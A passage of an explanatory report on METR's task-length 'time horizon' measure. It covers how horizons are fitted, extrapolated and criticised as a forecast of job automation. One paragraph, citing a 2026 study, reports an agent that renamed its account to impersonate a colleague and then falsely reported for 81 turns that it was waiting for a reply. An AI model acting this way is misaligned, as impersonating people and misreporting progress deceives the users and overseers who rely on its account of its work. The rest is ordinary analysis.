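# Whether task length is the right measure of difficulty for forecasting which jobs AI will automate

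## What task length measures and how it is used to forecast automation

Forecasters of how AI will change work need to order tasks by when AI will be able to do them. Since 2025, many have ordered them by task length, the time a competent person takes to complete a task, and have expected AI to manage increasingly long ones. A chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, popularized this measure. AI researchers and Wall Street investors now closely study each new point on the chart, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

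In May 2025 Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, noted that the best AI systems could complete roughly half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Most emails take less time than that to write, but billions of people were still writing their own. If length is what makes a task hard for AI, email should have been among the first tasks to be automated.

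Ho offered three explanations. First, METR had measured software tasks, and other work might be quite different. Second, a success rate of one half is far below what most work requires. Third, real tasks come bundled with other tasks and with information that the AI lacks. In Ho's own inbox, for example, an AI answering an email about a possible job would have to know whether Ho wanted the job and when Ho was free, and an AI following up on a conversation would have to know what the two people had said. Measuring these tasks by the time spent typing the reply does not account for the information they require.

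### Tasks, occupations and whose time counts

Economists who study automation usually treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks. Their standard source is O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. Researchers rate how well AI could handle each task and add up the ratings to get the occupation's exposure, an estimate of how much of its work AI could do or speed up. High exposure doesn't mean the job will disappear, because workers may still have to do the tasks that AI speeds up. O*NET doesn't list how long tasks take, so forecasters who want to use task length have to supply it themselves.

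METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation keeps its current measurements, defines a task as a coherent piece of work that cannot be trivially split into independent parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times, but debugging a complex system for a day is one long task, because each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

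The same piece of work can be a ten-minute task or a two-hour one, depending on whose time is counted. In one experiment, METR gave outside contractors issues from its own codebase, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' results were in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. METR suggests reading its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, so anyone who compares its figures with an experienced employee's working day has to correct for that.

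### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the task length at which an AI system succeeds at a stated rate (50% unless another rate is given). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

They began by timing people. Skilled professionals attempted each task, and the geometric mean of the successful attempts became its length. Next, AI agents attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent here is a language model plus software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Each attempt counted as a success or a failure, and where a task had a continuous score METR set a pass mark to match human performance. Finally, for each agent, the researchers fitted a curve relating its chance of success to task length:

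p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t the task length and h the agent's time horizon. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is called the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets the slope of this success curve, or how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

For an agent with a horizon of five hours and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms, β(log 5 − log 1) on a one-hour task is 0.86 × 1.61 = 1.38, and σ(1.38) gives an 80% chance of success. The chance is 50% on a five-hour task and 20% on a 25-hour task, where the value is −1.38. Each fivefold increase in length divides the odds of success by four. The log-odds, which are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, therefore fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length increases.

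A β of 0.86 is reasonable for these systems because it makes the 80% horizon five times shorter than the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. But the formula also allows much flatter slopes. If β were 0.1, the horizon would still be five hours, but the agent would succeed 54% of the time at one hour and 46% at 25 hours, so length would barely predict success. A headline horizon doesn't show how steep the slope is. It also doesn't show how success rates at the same task length differ between kinds of work. An agent with a five-hour horizon in programming and a one-hour horizon in accounting, with β at 0.86 for both, would complete 80% of one-hour programming tasks and 50% of one-hour accounting tasks.

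A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, attempted tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. By METR's count, it succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most tasks in that range, something other than length determined the outcome.

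### What METR measured in 2025, and where the measure stands

The March 2025 study used 170 tasks. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours, and seven from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning research problems. The other 66 were new single-step tasks that take seconds. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes a person three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a trading-simulation program with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours. People made more than 800 attempts at the tasks, totaling 2,529 hours, though the researchers estimated the lengths of 21 HCAST tasks. Of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, and the study used only those to set the lengths.

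Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of AI models against their release dates. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, which they added in a later revision, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days). Extending this trend, they estimated that AI would reach tasks of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They called the extrapolation naive because the trend might not continue and might not apply to real work.

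The trend has since steepened, by an amount that depends on the tasks and the starting year. When METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2019 stayed near seven months (196 days), but it was 131 days counting from 2023 and 89 days counting from 2024. Part of the change came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

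The suite also had few tasks hard enough for the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, got an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update introduced longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on the new suite doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at a seven-month doubling time. The update also added more open-ended work, and models remain weaker on it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows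 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recently estimated the horizon of the strongest available models at 30 to 40 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites the estimate in order to attack it. Todd inferred the figure from a general index of AI capability that has tracked the horizon in the past, so it is less certain than a direct measurement. If it is about right and the 3.6-month doubling continues, the horizon will reach a working month in the summer of 2027, about a year before the early end of the 2025 range.

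### From a time horizon to a forecast about jobs

Forecasters extrapolate the trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, started from the longest measured horizon, about five hours. At a little less than two doublings a year, it would reach somewhat under 20 hours by December. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours to allow for a recent speed-up. Less than two months later, in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she judged that forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was already estimated at 12 hours.

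That forecast covers software tasks, and applying it to an occupation takes another step. Suppose a bookkeeper has three tasks: reconciling a small account (15 minutes), preparing a monthly report (two hours) and closing the year's books (16 hours). The employer will hand over each task once AI succeeds at it 80% of the time. With a five-hour horizon and the slope used above, the 80% horizon is one hour, so only the reconciling qualifies. The monthly report needs one more doubling and the year-end books need four. All three tasks would therefore qualify in a little over 14 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or in 28 months if it doubles every seven.

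The calculation is easy to do and easy to believe. It rests on four premises:

1. Length measures difficulty for AI: the longer a task takes a person, the less likely an AI system is to complete it.
2. The relation holds across kinds of work, so that a two-hour accounting task is about as hard for AI as a two-hour programming task.
3. The time horizon keeps growing steadily.
4. A job's tasks become automatable once the horizon passes their length.

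Task length measures difficulty to the extent that AI succeeds less often as tasks of the same kind get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether AI agents will succeed at it, and suggested that this is because agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. But Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

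To test whether the relation between task length and AI success carries over from one kind of work to another, one has to compare success rates on tasks of the same length. Ho cites an analysis by Tamay Besiroglu in which chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days. By contrast, AI systems still did worse than people on the simple computer chores in a test called OSWorld. People needed a median of about 112 seconds for these and got about 73% right, while the best AI system in May 2025 got a little over 40%. METR's follow-up found similar exponential growth in other fields but different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. This is a problem for the bookkeeper's forecast, which used a horizon measured on programming tasks.

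OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has data on both of these premises, from coding agents working on the company's own research. In October, agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, so longer tasks were harder. But success varied much more by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Some of that variation may be due to length, if monitoring tasks tend to be short.

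Steady growth is the premise with the most data behind it. The doubling times above support fast growth, but "steady" is a generous description when they range from 89 to 207 days depending on the choice of tasks and years. A trend on test tasks also may not show up in daily work. Naam points to OpenAI's internal figures, on which the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. Naam puts that horizon at about 16 minutes after adjustments, and the equivalent at Google at about nine. Both are far shorter than Todd's 30 to 40 hours, although the success rates differ and so, probably, do the people whose time sets the task lengths.

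The last premise, that a task becomes automatable once the horizon passes its length, depends heavily on the success rate an employer demands. If β stays at 0.86, each doubling of the horizon adds about 0.6 to the log-odds of success at every length. A task that AI now completes half the time would then need 2.3 more doublings to reach 80% and 7.7 to reach 99%. At the current pace, reaching 80% would take eight months and reaching 99% more than two years.

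High standards could account for the unwritten emails of 2025. With a one-hour horizon, Ho calculated, the 99% horizon was under a minute. That explanation has since worn thin, because on the same kind of curve a horizon of 35 hours puts 99% success at about ten minutes, longer than plenty of emails take. (The figure is rough. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, which would require many more very short tasks.)

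AI may pass a test task of a given length and still fail at the job. METR's tasks are self-contained, with a clear goal and an automatic check. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that at work it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals can shift, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result was good. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, came close to testing this directly by giving six current models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

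## Why longer tasks might be harder for AI, and when they are not

The idea of ranking AI systems by how long people need for a task predates METR's chart. Kwa and colleagues credit it to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who described it in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people can do. Ngo wanted a scale instead of a single threshold, so he called a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-minute AGI would beat them at answering questions about a short passage, and a one-day AGI would beat them at negotiating a business deal. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from becoming one-hour AGIs.

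This test is much stricter than METR's, which requires success only half the time on software tasks. A system with a one-day time horizon could be far from a one-day AGI. Both tests treat task length as the right measure of difficulty, and Ngo gave some reasons for this. Staying coherent over time is difficult even for people. The longer a model works, the further it gets from the situations in its training data. Training on long tasks also takes more computing power and more real time, so developers can collect fewer examples. These are decent reasons to expect success to fall as tasks get longer, but they don't show how fast. The usual argument about the rate treats a task as a chain of steps.

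### A chain of steps

Suppose a task has N steps, each of which depends on the one before. An agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and one wrong step ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability p^N. Setting this equal to one half gives the chain length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

N = ln 2 / (−ln p)

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. When the error rate per step, e, is small, the number of steps it has a 50% chance of completing is about 0.693/e, so a tenfold cut in errors makes that number ten times larger. If each step takes a person about the same time, the time horizon also becomes ten times longer.

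This is why small gains in per-step reliability can look like large jumps in ability. On a 693-step task, an agent that is 99% reliable at each step finishes about one attempt in a thousand, while one that is 99.9% reliable finishes about half.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a version of this argument about language models in 2023, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) restates it. If a model gets each token (a word or piece of a word) wrong with probability e, the probability that a text of n tokens has no errors is (1 − e)^n. Something close to this happens on long, repetitive tasks. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) studied three language models on arithmetic and other tasks of this kind. They argue that small errors build up in the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text, until the total crosses a threshold and the model outputs something wrong.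 A formula with two adjustable numbers matched the measured accuracy on a variety of these tasks, with some deviations.

### Ord's half-life, and why he gave it up

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) applied the chain to METR's data, with minutes in place of steps. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing for each minute of work a person would need. Its success rate on a task of length t is then 2^(−t/h), where h is the time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes eight-hour tasks half the time completes 16-hour tasks a quarter of the time, even if each 16-hour task is just two eight-hour tasks in a row.

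Ord found that this curve fits METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. It also explains why the 50% and 80% horizons have doubled at the same pace, since halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate.

But Ord's curve, which assumes a constant failure rate, fit only loosely. It predicts that a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, it was a quarter (15 minutes against 59), and Kwa and colleagues found ratios of a quarter to a sixth across models. This means success fell more gradually with task length than the curve predicts. It fell even more gradually for METR's human testers, who succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, where a constant failure rate implies a much lower success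 rate.

In February 2026, Ord dropped the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change during a task. The curve's parameter k equals 1 if the rate is constant and is below 1 if it declines. The fitted k was below 1 for every AI model, near 0.6 for most of them, and about 0.37 for people.

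This matters a good deal for jobs that need reliable work. Ord reports that Hamilton's curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve gives, and that the two fit the data almost equally well. At that ratio, an AI system with a 35-hour time horizon would have a 99% horizon of about half a minute instead of about ten minutes, and many emails would again be too long for it to handle with 99% reliability.

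Ord explained in 2025 how the failure rate across all tasks can decline over time even if it is constant within each task. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and agents fail the hard ones early, so the tasks that remain are the easy ones. The decline therefore doesn't by itself show that agents get steadier as they work.

GPT-5's results point the same way. On about two-thirds of the tasks near its time horizon, its attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If every attempt were a coin flip, six attempts would all agree on only about 3% of tasks, so random slips can't be the main reason for failure. A 2026 blog post, *a slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing*, offers a better explanation, in which a task's length is a noisy count of its demanding subtasks and the failure rate per subtask is the share that the agent can't yet do. If the agent can't do 2% of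 them, a task with 35 demanding subtasks is slightly more likely than not to include at least one it can't do.

The arithmetic is the same as for slips, but retrying doesn't help if the task contains a step that the agent can't do. With slips, an employer who can check the results can give an agent six independent tries at a task it completes half the time and get at least one good result 98% of the time.

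### Do longer tasks have more steps?

The chain argument is about steps, and it carries over to length only if longer tasks have proportionally more of them. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, turned this into something a forecaster can estimate. They suppose that a task of length T contains N critical actions, each of which the agent must get through without a fatal error, and that

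N = N₀ × T^γ

N₀ is the number of critical actions in a task of unit length, and γ determines how quickly that number grows with task length. A task ten times as long has ten times as many critical actions if γ is 1, but only about 1.8 times as many if γ is 0.25.

An AI model can take some number of critical actions, B, before its first fatal error, and it succeeds if B is at least N, the number the task requires. B varies between attempts. If its logarithm follows a logistic distribution (a bell shape with slightly fat tails) with spread σ, the result is exactly the S-shaped success curve that METR fits, with slope −γ/σ. The slope therefore reflects how strongly the number of dependent steps grows with task length. A γ of 0.25 is plausible, because Mertens and colleagues measured a slope on text-based work across the economy that is about a quarter of the slope in METR's data.

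The weakness of this account is that only the ratio of γ to σ can be estimated from the data, so a flat slope could mean either that long tasks have few extra dependent steps or that models' breaking points vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Mertens and colleagues offer the account as one possible foundation for their curve and say that their measurements don't depend on it.

### The practical case for length

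Counting the steps directly would avoid the problem, but there is no agreed definition of a step. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, David Rein, a METR researcher and co-author of the time-horizon study, said that one intuition behind the measure is the number of actions a task requires. He called that number "mushy" and said it is probably harder to estimate than time.

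Rein defends task length mostly on practical grounds. People know what two hours of work is, and time puts very different tasks on one scale, from picking a file name in seconds to research engineering that takes eight or ten hours. An ordinary benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty and stops being informative once AI systems master it. METR could put GPT-2 and a 2025 model on the same chart because the chart has no such ceiling, as long as someone keeps adding longer tasks.

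Length also lets researchers choose tasks without looking at how AI performs on them. Kwa and colleagues point out that the makers of some benchmarks, including HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, kept only questions that the best models got wrong. This makes AI look worse relative to people than it is, and each new round of filtering makes scores harder to compare over time.

The least obvious part of the case for measuring task length is that it leaves out expertise. Rein had worked on GPQA, a set of roughly PhD-level science questions that AI models mastered fairly soon. Models could also solve olympiad mathematics problems while still failing at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight, and Rein wanted to measure whatever they were missing. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that multiplying 67 by 34 and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes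 for people who can do them, although the equation is harder in some sense. Rein accepted the example. Many benchmarks already track how few people can do something, and METR wanted a measure closer to the ability to act over time.

That separation is not clean, though. One of the longest tasks Rein described is finding two inputs that give the same output in a modified version of MD5, an old scrambling algorithm. He said it takes a long time more because of the expertise it needs than because of the number of actions. METR also hasn't tried every alternative. Rein said that length explains a decent amount of the variation in AI success and that "there are definitely other things that are going on."

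### Long tasks that are easy and short ones that are hard

A task can take a person a long time because it involves a lot of material, even if its steps depend little on one another. METR gives the example of searching for needles in a 10-million-word haystack. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 670 hours, or four working months, to get through it. But searching one page doesn't depend on what was found on another, so a thousand copies of an AI can search 10,000 words each. In 2025, Ho at Epoch AI noted that AI systems could already quickly retrieve information from texts that would take most people days to read.

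METR's definition of a task excludes long work made up of unrelated short pieces, but forecasters can rarely exclude it. A law firm's records may show that an associate spent 80 hours on a case, but not whether the associate spent them reading 4,000 unrelated documents or building one argument. Both jobs take 80 hours, but building the argument has much greater serial depth, which is the number of steps that have to happen in order because each relies on the last.

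A long proof is a good example of serial depth. If the third lemma is false, everything built on it fails, and extra workers can't start on the final step before someone has established the earlier ones. The chain argument is about serial depth. It applies to volume only in that more items mean more chances to get one wrong, and an error in one of 4,000 documents need not spoil the others.

Waiting makes a task longer without necessarily making it harder. A technician who sets up a culture in ten minutes and reads the result the next morning has done perhaps 20 minutes of work over a day. METR times people working as quickly as they can, but workplace estimates may well include the wait. Waiting can still cause problems for an agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner,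 where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Some tasks are long only because people are slow at them. A person who works out the balance of a 30-year loan by hand, month by month, needs hours, and each of the 360 balances depends on the one before. An agent writes a few lines of code to do the calculation and doesn't have to work through the 360 steps itself. Ord makes the same point about rote mathematics. On METR's tasks, agents are faster than people partly because they look up fewer things and often write in one go what a person would write in several drafts.

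Conversely, a very short task can rest on a lot of earlier work. In the comments under Ngo's post, someone who had helped to design an unusual kind of lidar (a sensor that measures distance with lasers) said they had spent a month or two working out how to think about it. After that, if a colleague suggested a laser with lower peak power, the commenter could list the good and bad effects on performance within seconds. An AI that had read the entire internet but hadn't done that thinking would have had little to go on.

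Ngo replied that the relevant task was the month of research, and that testing an AI on the quick answers alone was unfair. That seems right for grading AI, but it helps much less with forecasting which jobs AI will automate, because an experienced worker's day is full of such quick answers, and anyone timing the work will record only the seconds each one takes.

The same commenter compared two tasks that would each take a person a month: summarising a 10,000-page book and doing original research on lidar. In 2023 the commenter expected AI to manage the first soon, and the second only after new algorithmic breakthroughs. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't master all one-month tasks at once, but expected it to master them closer together than people would otherwise think. Ngo also doubted that the summary was so easy, because AI might soon write a passable one but wouldn't beat what an expert could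 write in a month until significantly later. The disagreement is partly about the standard of success, which can make a task much easier or harder for AI without changing how long the task takes a person.

### Agents that catch their own mistakes

The chain's strictest assumption is that a single error ruins the whole task, which isn't true of most work. A programmer whose code won't run, for example, can read the error message and fix the line. If an agent gets a share e of its steps wrong but repairs a share c of those mistakes before they do lasting damage, only e(1 − c) of its steps are fatal, and its chance of success falls to 50% at 0.693/(e(1 − c)) steps. An agent that gets 1% of steps wrong and repairs nine in ten of those mistakes has a 50% horizon of 693 steps. That is ten times its horizon without repairs, though it is no more accurate on any single step.

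Wang and colleagues work through an example in which a mistake can persist without ending the run. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of becoming unrecoverable. If the agent can't repair errors, about 10% of runs are still recoverable after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance per step of fixing an error, about 60% are. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how much success on long tasks depends on noticing and fixing errors.

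Agents have become better at recovering from their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that repeating an action that had already failed was the main problem in 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but in only two of 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. Small models are still poor at recovering. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recovered from about 19% of its erroneous steps in tests.

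AI agents often have the information they need to recover from a mistake. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, using Claude to annotate them. In 72% of the runs, a message or observation contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents recover, but it does show that many fatal errors could have been caught.

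When errors persist, success can fall even faster than the chain predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 attempts by ten models at tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 76% of the short tasks, which implies 33% on tasks four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22%. *Beyond pass@1* suggests that an agent tends to stick with a wrong idea once it has formed one. The drop was smaller across all ten models. Their average success fell from 76% on short tasks to about 51% on long ones, and was still 52% on the longest. The three strongest models succeeded on at least 79% of the longest tasks. Averaging strong and weak models flattens the curve somewhat, but length was not much of an obstacle for those three.

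To recover from an error, a model usually needs something outside itself to show that the error has occurred. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models correcting themselves with only their own judgement don't reliably improve and sometimes get worse. In one comparison, GPT-3.5 fixed 27% of its own errors, while a much more accurate model fixed 17%, perhaps because the errors a strong model still makes are the ones it can't see. Tools can also help. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved checkpoints of an agent's work so that the agent could return to an earlier state knowing what had gone wrong, and its success rate on long engineering assignments rose.

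*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most extreme demonstration, using the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Every move depends on the last, and each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Leading AI models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, which would take a person 12 days at one move a second without sleep.

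Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a fresh call to a small model, discarded answers that showed signs of confusion, and kept asking until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. Suppose each answer is right 99% of the time and there is only one plausible wrong answer. With a required lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves, so a run of a million moves has about a 99% chance of being free of errors. Without voting, that chance is effectively zero. Their system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

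Voting works here because the steps are tiny, the researchers defined them in advance, and each has one correct answer. Meyerson and colleagues leave open how an AI would find such steps itself. Ho notes that if every task could be split into such steps, an AI able to do any one-second task could in principle automate the whole economy. Most work can't be split this way, because each piece depends on the context of the others, and when the result is bad it can be very hard to tell which piece caused the problem.

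## How well length predicts success on software tasks

Task length predicts success well on software tasks, where researchers have tested it most thoroughly, mostly with METR's own tasks. For each task, Kwa and colleagues averaged the success rates of all the models they tested. A straight line relating this average to the logarithm of task length accounts for about 83% of the variation between tasks (R² ≈ 0.83). Each doubling of length lowers average success by about seven percentage points.

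### Why the average fits better than any single result

Averaging over models hides how abruptly a single model goes from succeeding to failing. Suppose the six strongest of ten models always succeed at a task and the other four always fail, so average success is 60%. On a slightly easier task, the seventh model also always succeeds. The average rises by only ten points, even though that model went from always failing to always succeeding. Average success can therefore stay close to the trend line even when length is a poor predictor of whether a particular model can do a particular task.

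Real results come fairly close to this all-or-nothing pattern. Drew Nguyen and Fithian looked at AI systems' repeated attempts at METR's tasks. In 83% of cases, one system's attempts at one task either all succeeded or all failed. They calculated that this would happen only about 60% of the time if each outcome were random, with odds set by the task's length.

The fit also depends heavily on the wide range of task lengths, from about a second to 30 hours. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025, reran the analysis without the single-step tasks that take people seconds. The slope barely changed, but R² fell to 0.51. A METR researcher replied that a narrower range lowers R² by itself. If every task took 47 minutes, length couldn't explain any of the differences in success between them, and R² would be zero even if longer tasks were harder.

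A rough calculation shows how much R² depends on the range of task lengths. Assume that tasks are spread evenly over the doublings in length from one second to 30 hours, and that they scatter around the line by the same amount at every length. An R² of 0.83 then implies a typical miss of about 15 percentage points. With the same line and scatter, R² would be about 0.67 for tasks between one minute and 30 hours, and only about 0.14 for tasks between one hour and eight. The reader's 0.51 is below 0.67, perhaps because the single-step tasks were unusually predictable, with every model from GPT-3.5 on getting at least 95% of them right. Of these three ranges, length helps least between one hour and eight, which is the range that matters for forecasting whether AI will take over a one-hour task before a four-hour one.

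### What length leaves out

Kwa and colleagues also checked whether the same tasks are hard for different models. Across tasks, the success rates of two models had an average correlation of 0.71. This is partly because all models do worse on longer tasks. To remove the effect of length, the researchers took each model's success rate on each task, subtracted the rate predicted from its time horizon, and divided the result by the predicted rate. They called this the excess success rate. For example, a model that succeeds 60% of the time on a task where the prediction is 40% has an excess of one half.

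Different models' excesses on the same tasks had an average correlation of 0.38, so something besides length makes a task easier or harder for many models at once. If length were the only thing that made tasks hard for all models, the excesses would be uncorrelated. Messiness, discussed later in the report, is one candidate.

Some of the 0.38 may come from errors in the task lengths. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of single attempts by people fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. A person could therefore take two hours on a task whose true length is 40 minutes. All models would then do better on it than its recorded length suggests, which would look like a shared strength. Averaging several people's times reduces the error, but many of the longest tasks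 have no measured times.

Length can also fail to predict success for reasons unrelated to timing. In one of METR's tasks, a person or an agent has to search a set of folders for a fact in a particular report. Kwa and colleagues made a harder version by replacing the folder names with random numbers and the file names with meaningless ones, and by not saying which report contained the fact. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", so o1 often searched for exactly those words, found nothing because the file used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more broadly. This is a single task, but the change that more than doubled the time people needed made the task easier for the model.

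### Estimating difficulty from the results

Nguyen and Fithian tackled the problem more systematically, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They borrowed item-response theory, which test designers use to estimate how able students are and how hard questions are from the same set of answers. Their formula for the log-odds of success is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

where α is the AI system's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and β is a slope that all systems share. METR's formula has almost the same form, but it fixes each task's difficulty in advance as the logarithm of the time people take. Nguyen and Fithian let the results help to set it. A task that strong systems fail gets a high θ, whatever its length.

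They then asked how difficulty depends on length:

θ = f(log t) + family effect + remainder

The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It never decreases as tasks get longer, but it can curve, whereas METR's method assumes a straight line. The family effect covers what similar tasks have in common, and the remainder is specific to each task. The suite has 79 families, such as crosswords of different sizes. The fitting procedure alternates between the two formulas, using the current f to improve the difficulty estimates, then using those estimates to update f. It also gives less weight to repeated attempts by the same system at the same task, because their results often agree.

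The fitted f is close to a straight line, except between two and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes people half an hour is therefore about as hard for AI as one that takes them a few minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian don't settle why the curve flattens there, but Kwa and colleagues may have part of the answer. They watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If that overhead varies a lot between tasks, the recorded times in this range partly measure time spent on instructions and submission.

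The bent curve also predicts success better than a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families, fitted their formulas to the rest and scored the predictions for the missing ones. The bent curve predicted better on all 12 scoring measures. Most of the gain came from AI systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, the generation around GPT-4. The two versions nearly coincide for the strongest systems, so the correction changes the history of the trend more than the latest estimates.

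### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian propose two tests for any measure used as a proxy for difficulty, such as task length. The first, predictiveness, is whether the measure predicts how hard tasks are for AI, and so whether AI succeeds at them. If it doesn't, even a huge rise in the time horizon means little. For example, if the slope of the curve relating success to task length were only 0.1, a system with a 25-hour horizon would complete 58% of one-hour tasks, compared with 50% for a system with a one-hour horizon.

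A measure of difficulty is comparable if the same difference in the measure means the same difference in difficulty everywhere on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian judge that length predicts success on METR's suite well overall but weakly between two and 30 minutes, and that weak stretch breaks comparability. When the best horizon rose from four minutes to 15, success rates at every task length rose much less than they did with other jumps on the chart.

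Where difficulty barely rises with length, length gives almost no guide to which tasks AI will manage first, so a worker's five-minute and 25-minute tasks should become automatable at about the same time. A forecast that spaces them out by doublings of the horizon will get their order and the gaps between them wrong. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason in principle why tasks longer than 30 hours should stay on the straight part of the curve relating difficulty to length. If difficulty levels off between a day and a week, horizons could jump across that range after a modest improvement, and if it steepens, they could stall there. Fitting a straight line would not reveal either pattern.

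METR predicted results on unseen task families better when it gave all models the same slope relating task length to success than when it fitted a separate slope for each model. Length may affect weak and strong models about equally, or the data may be too noisy to show the differences.

### Freelance jobs and their prices

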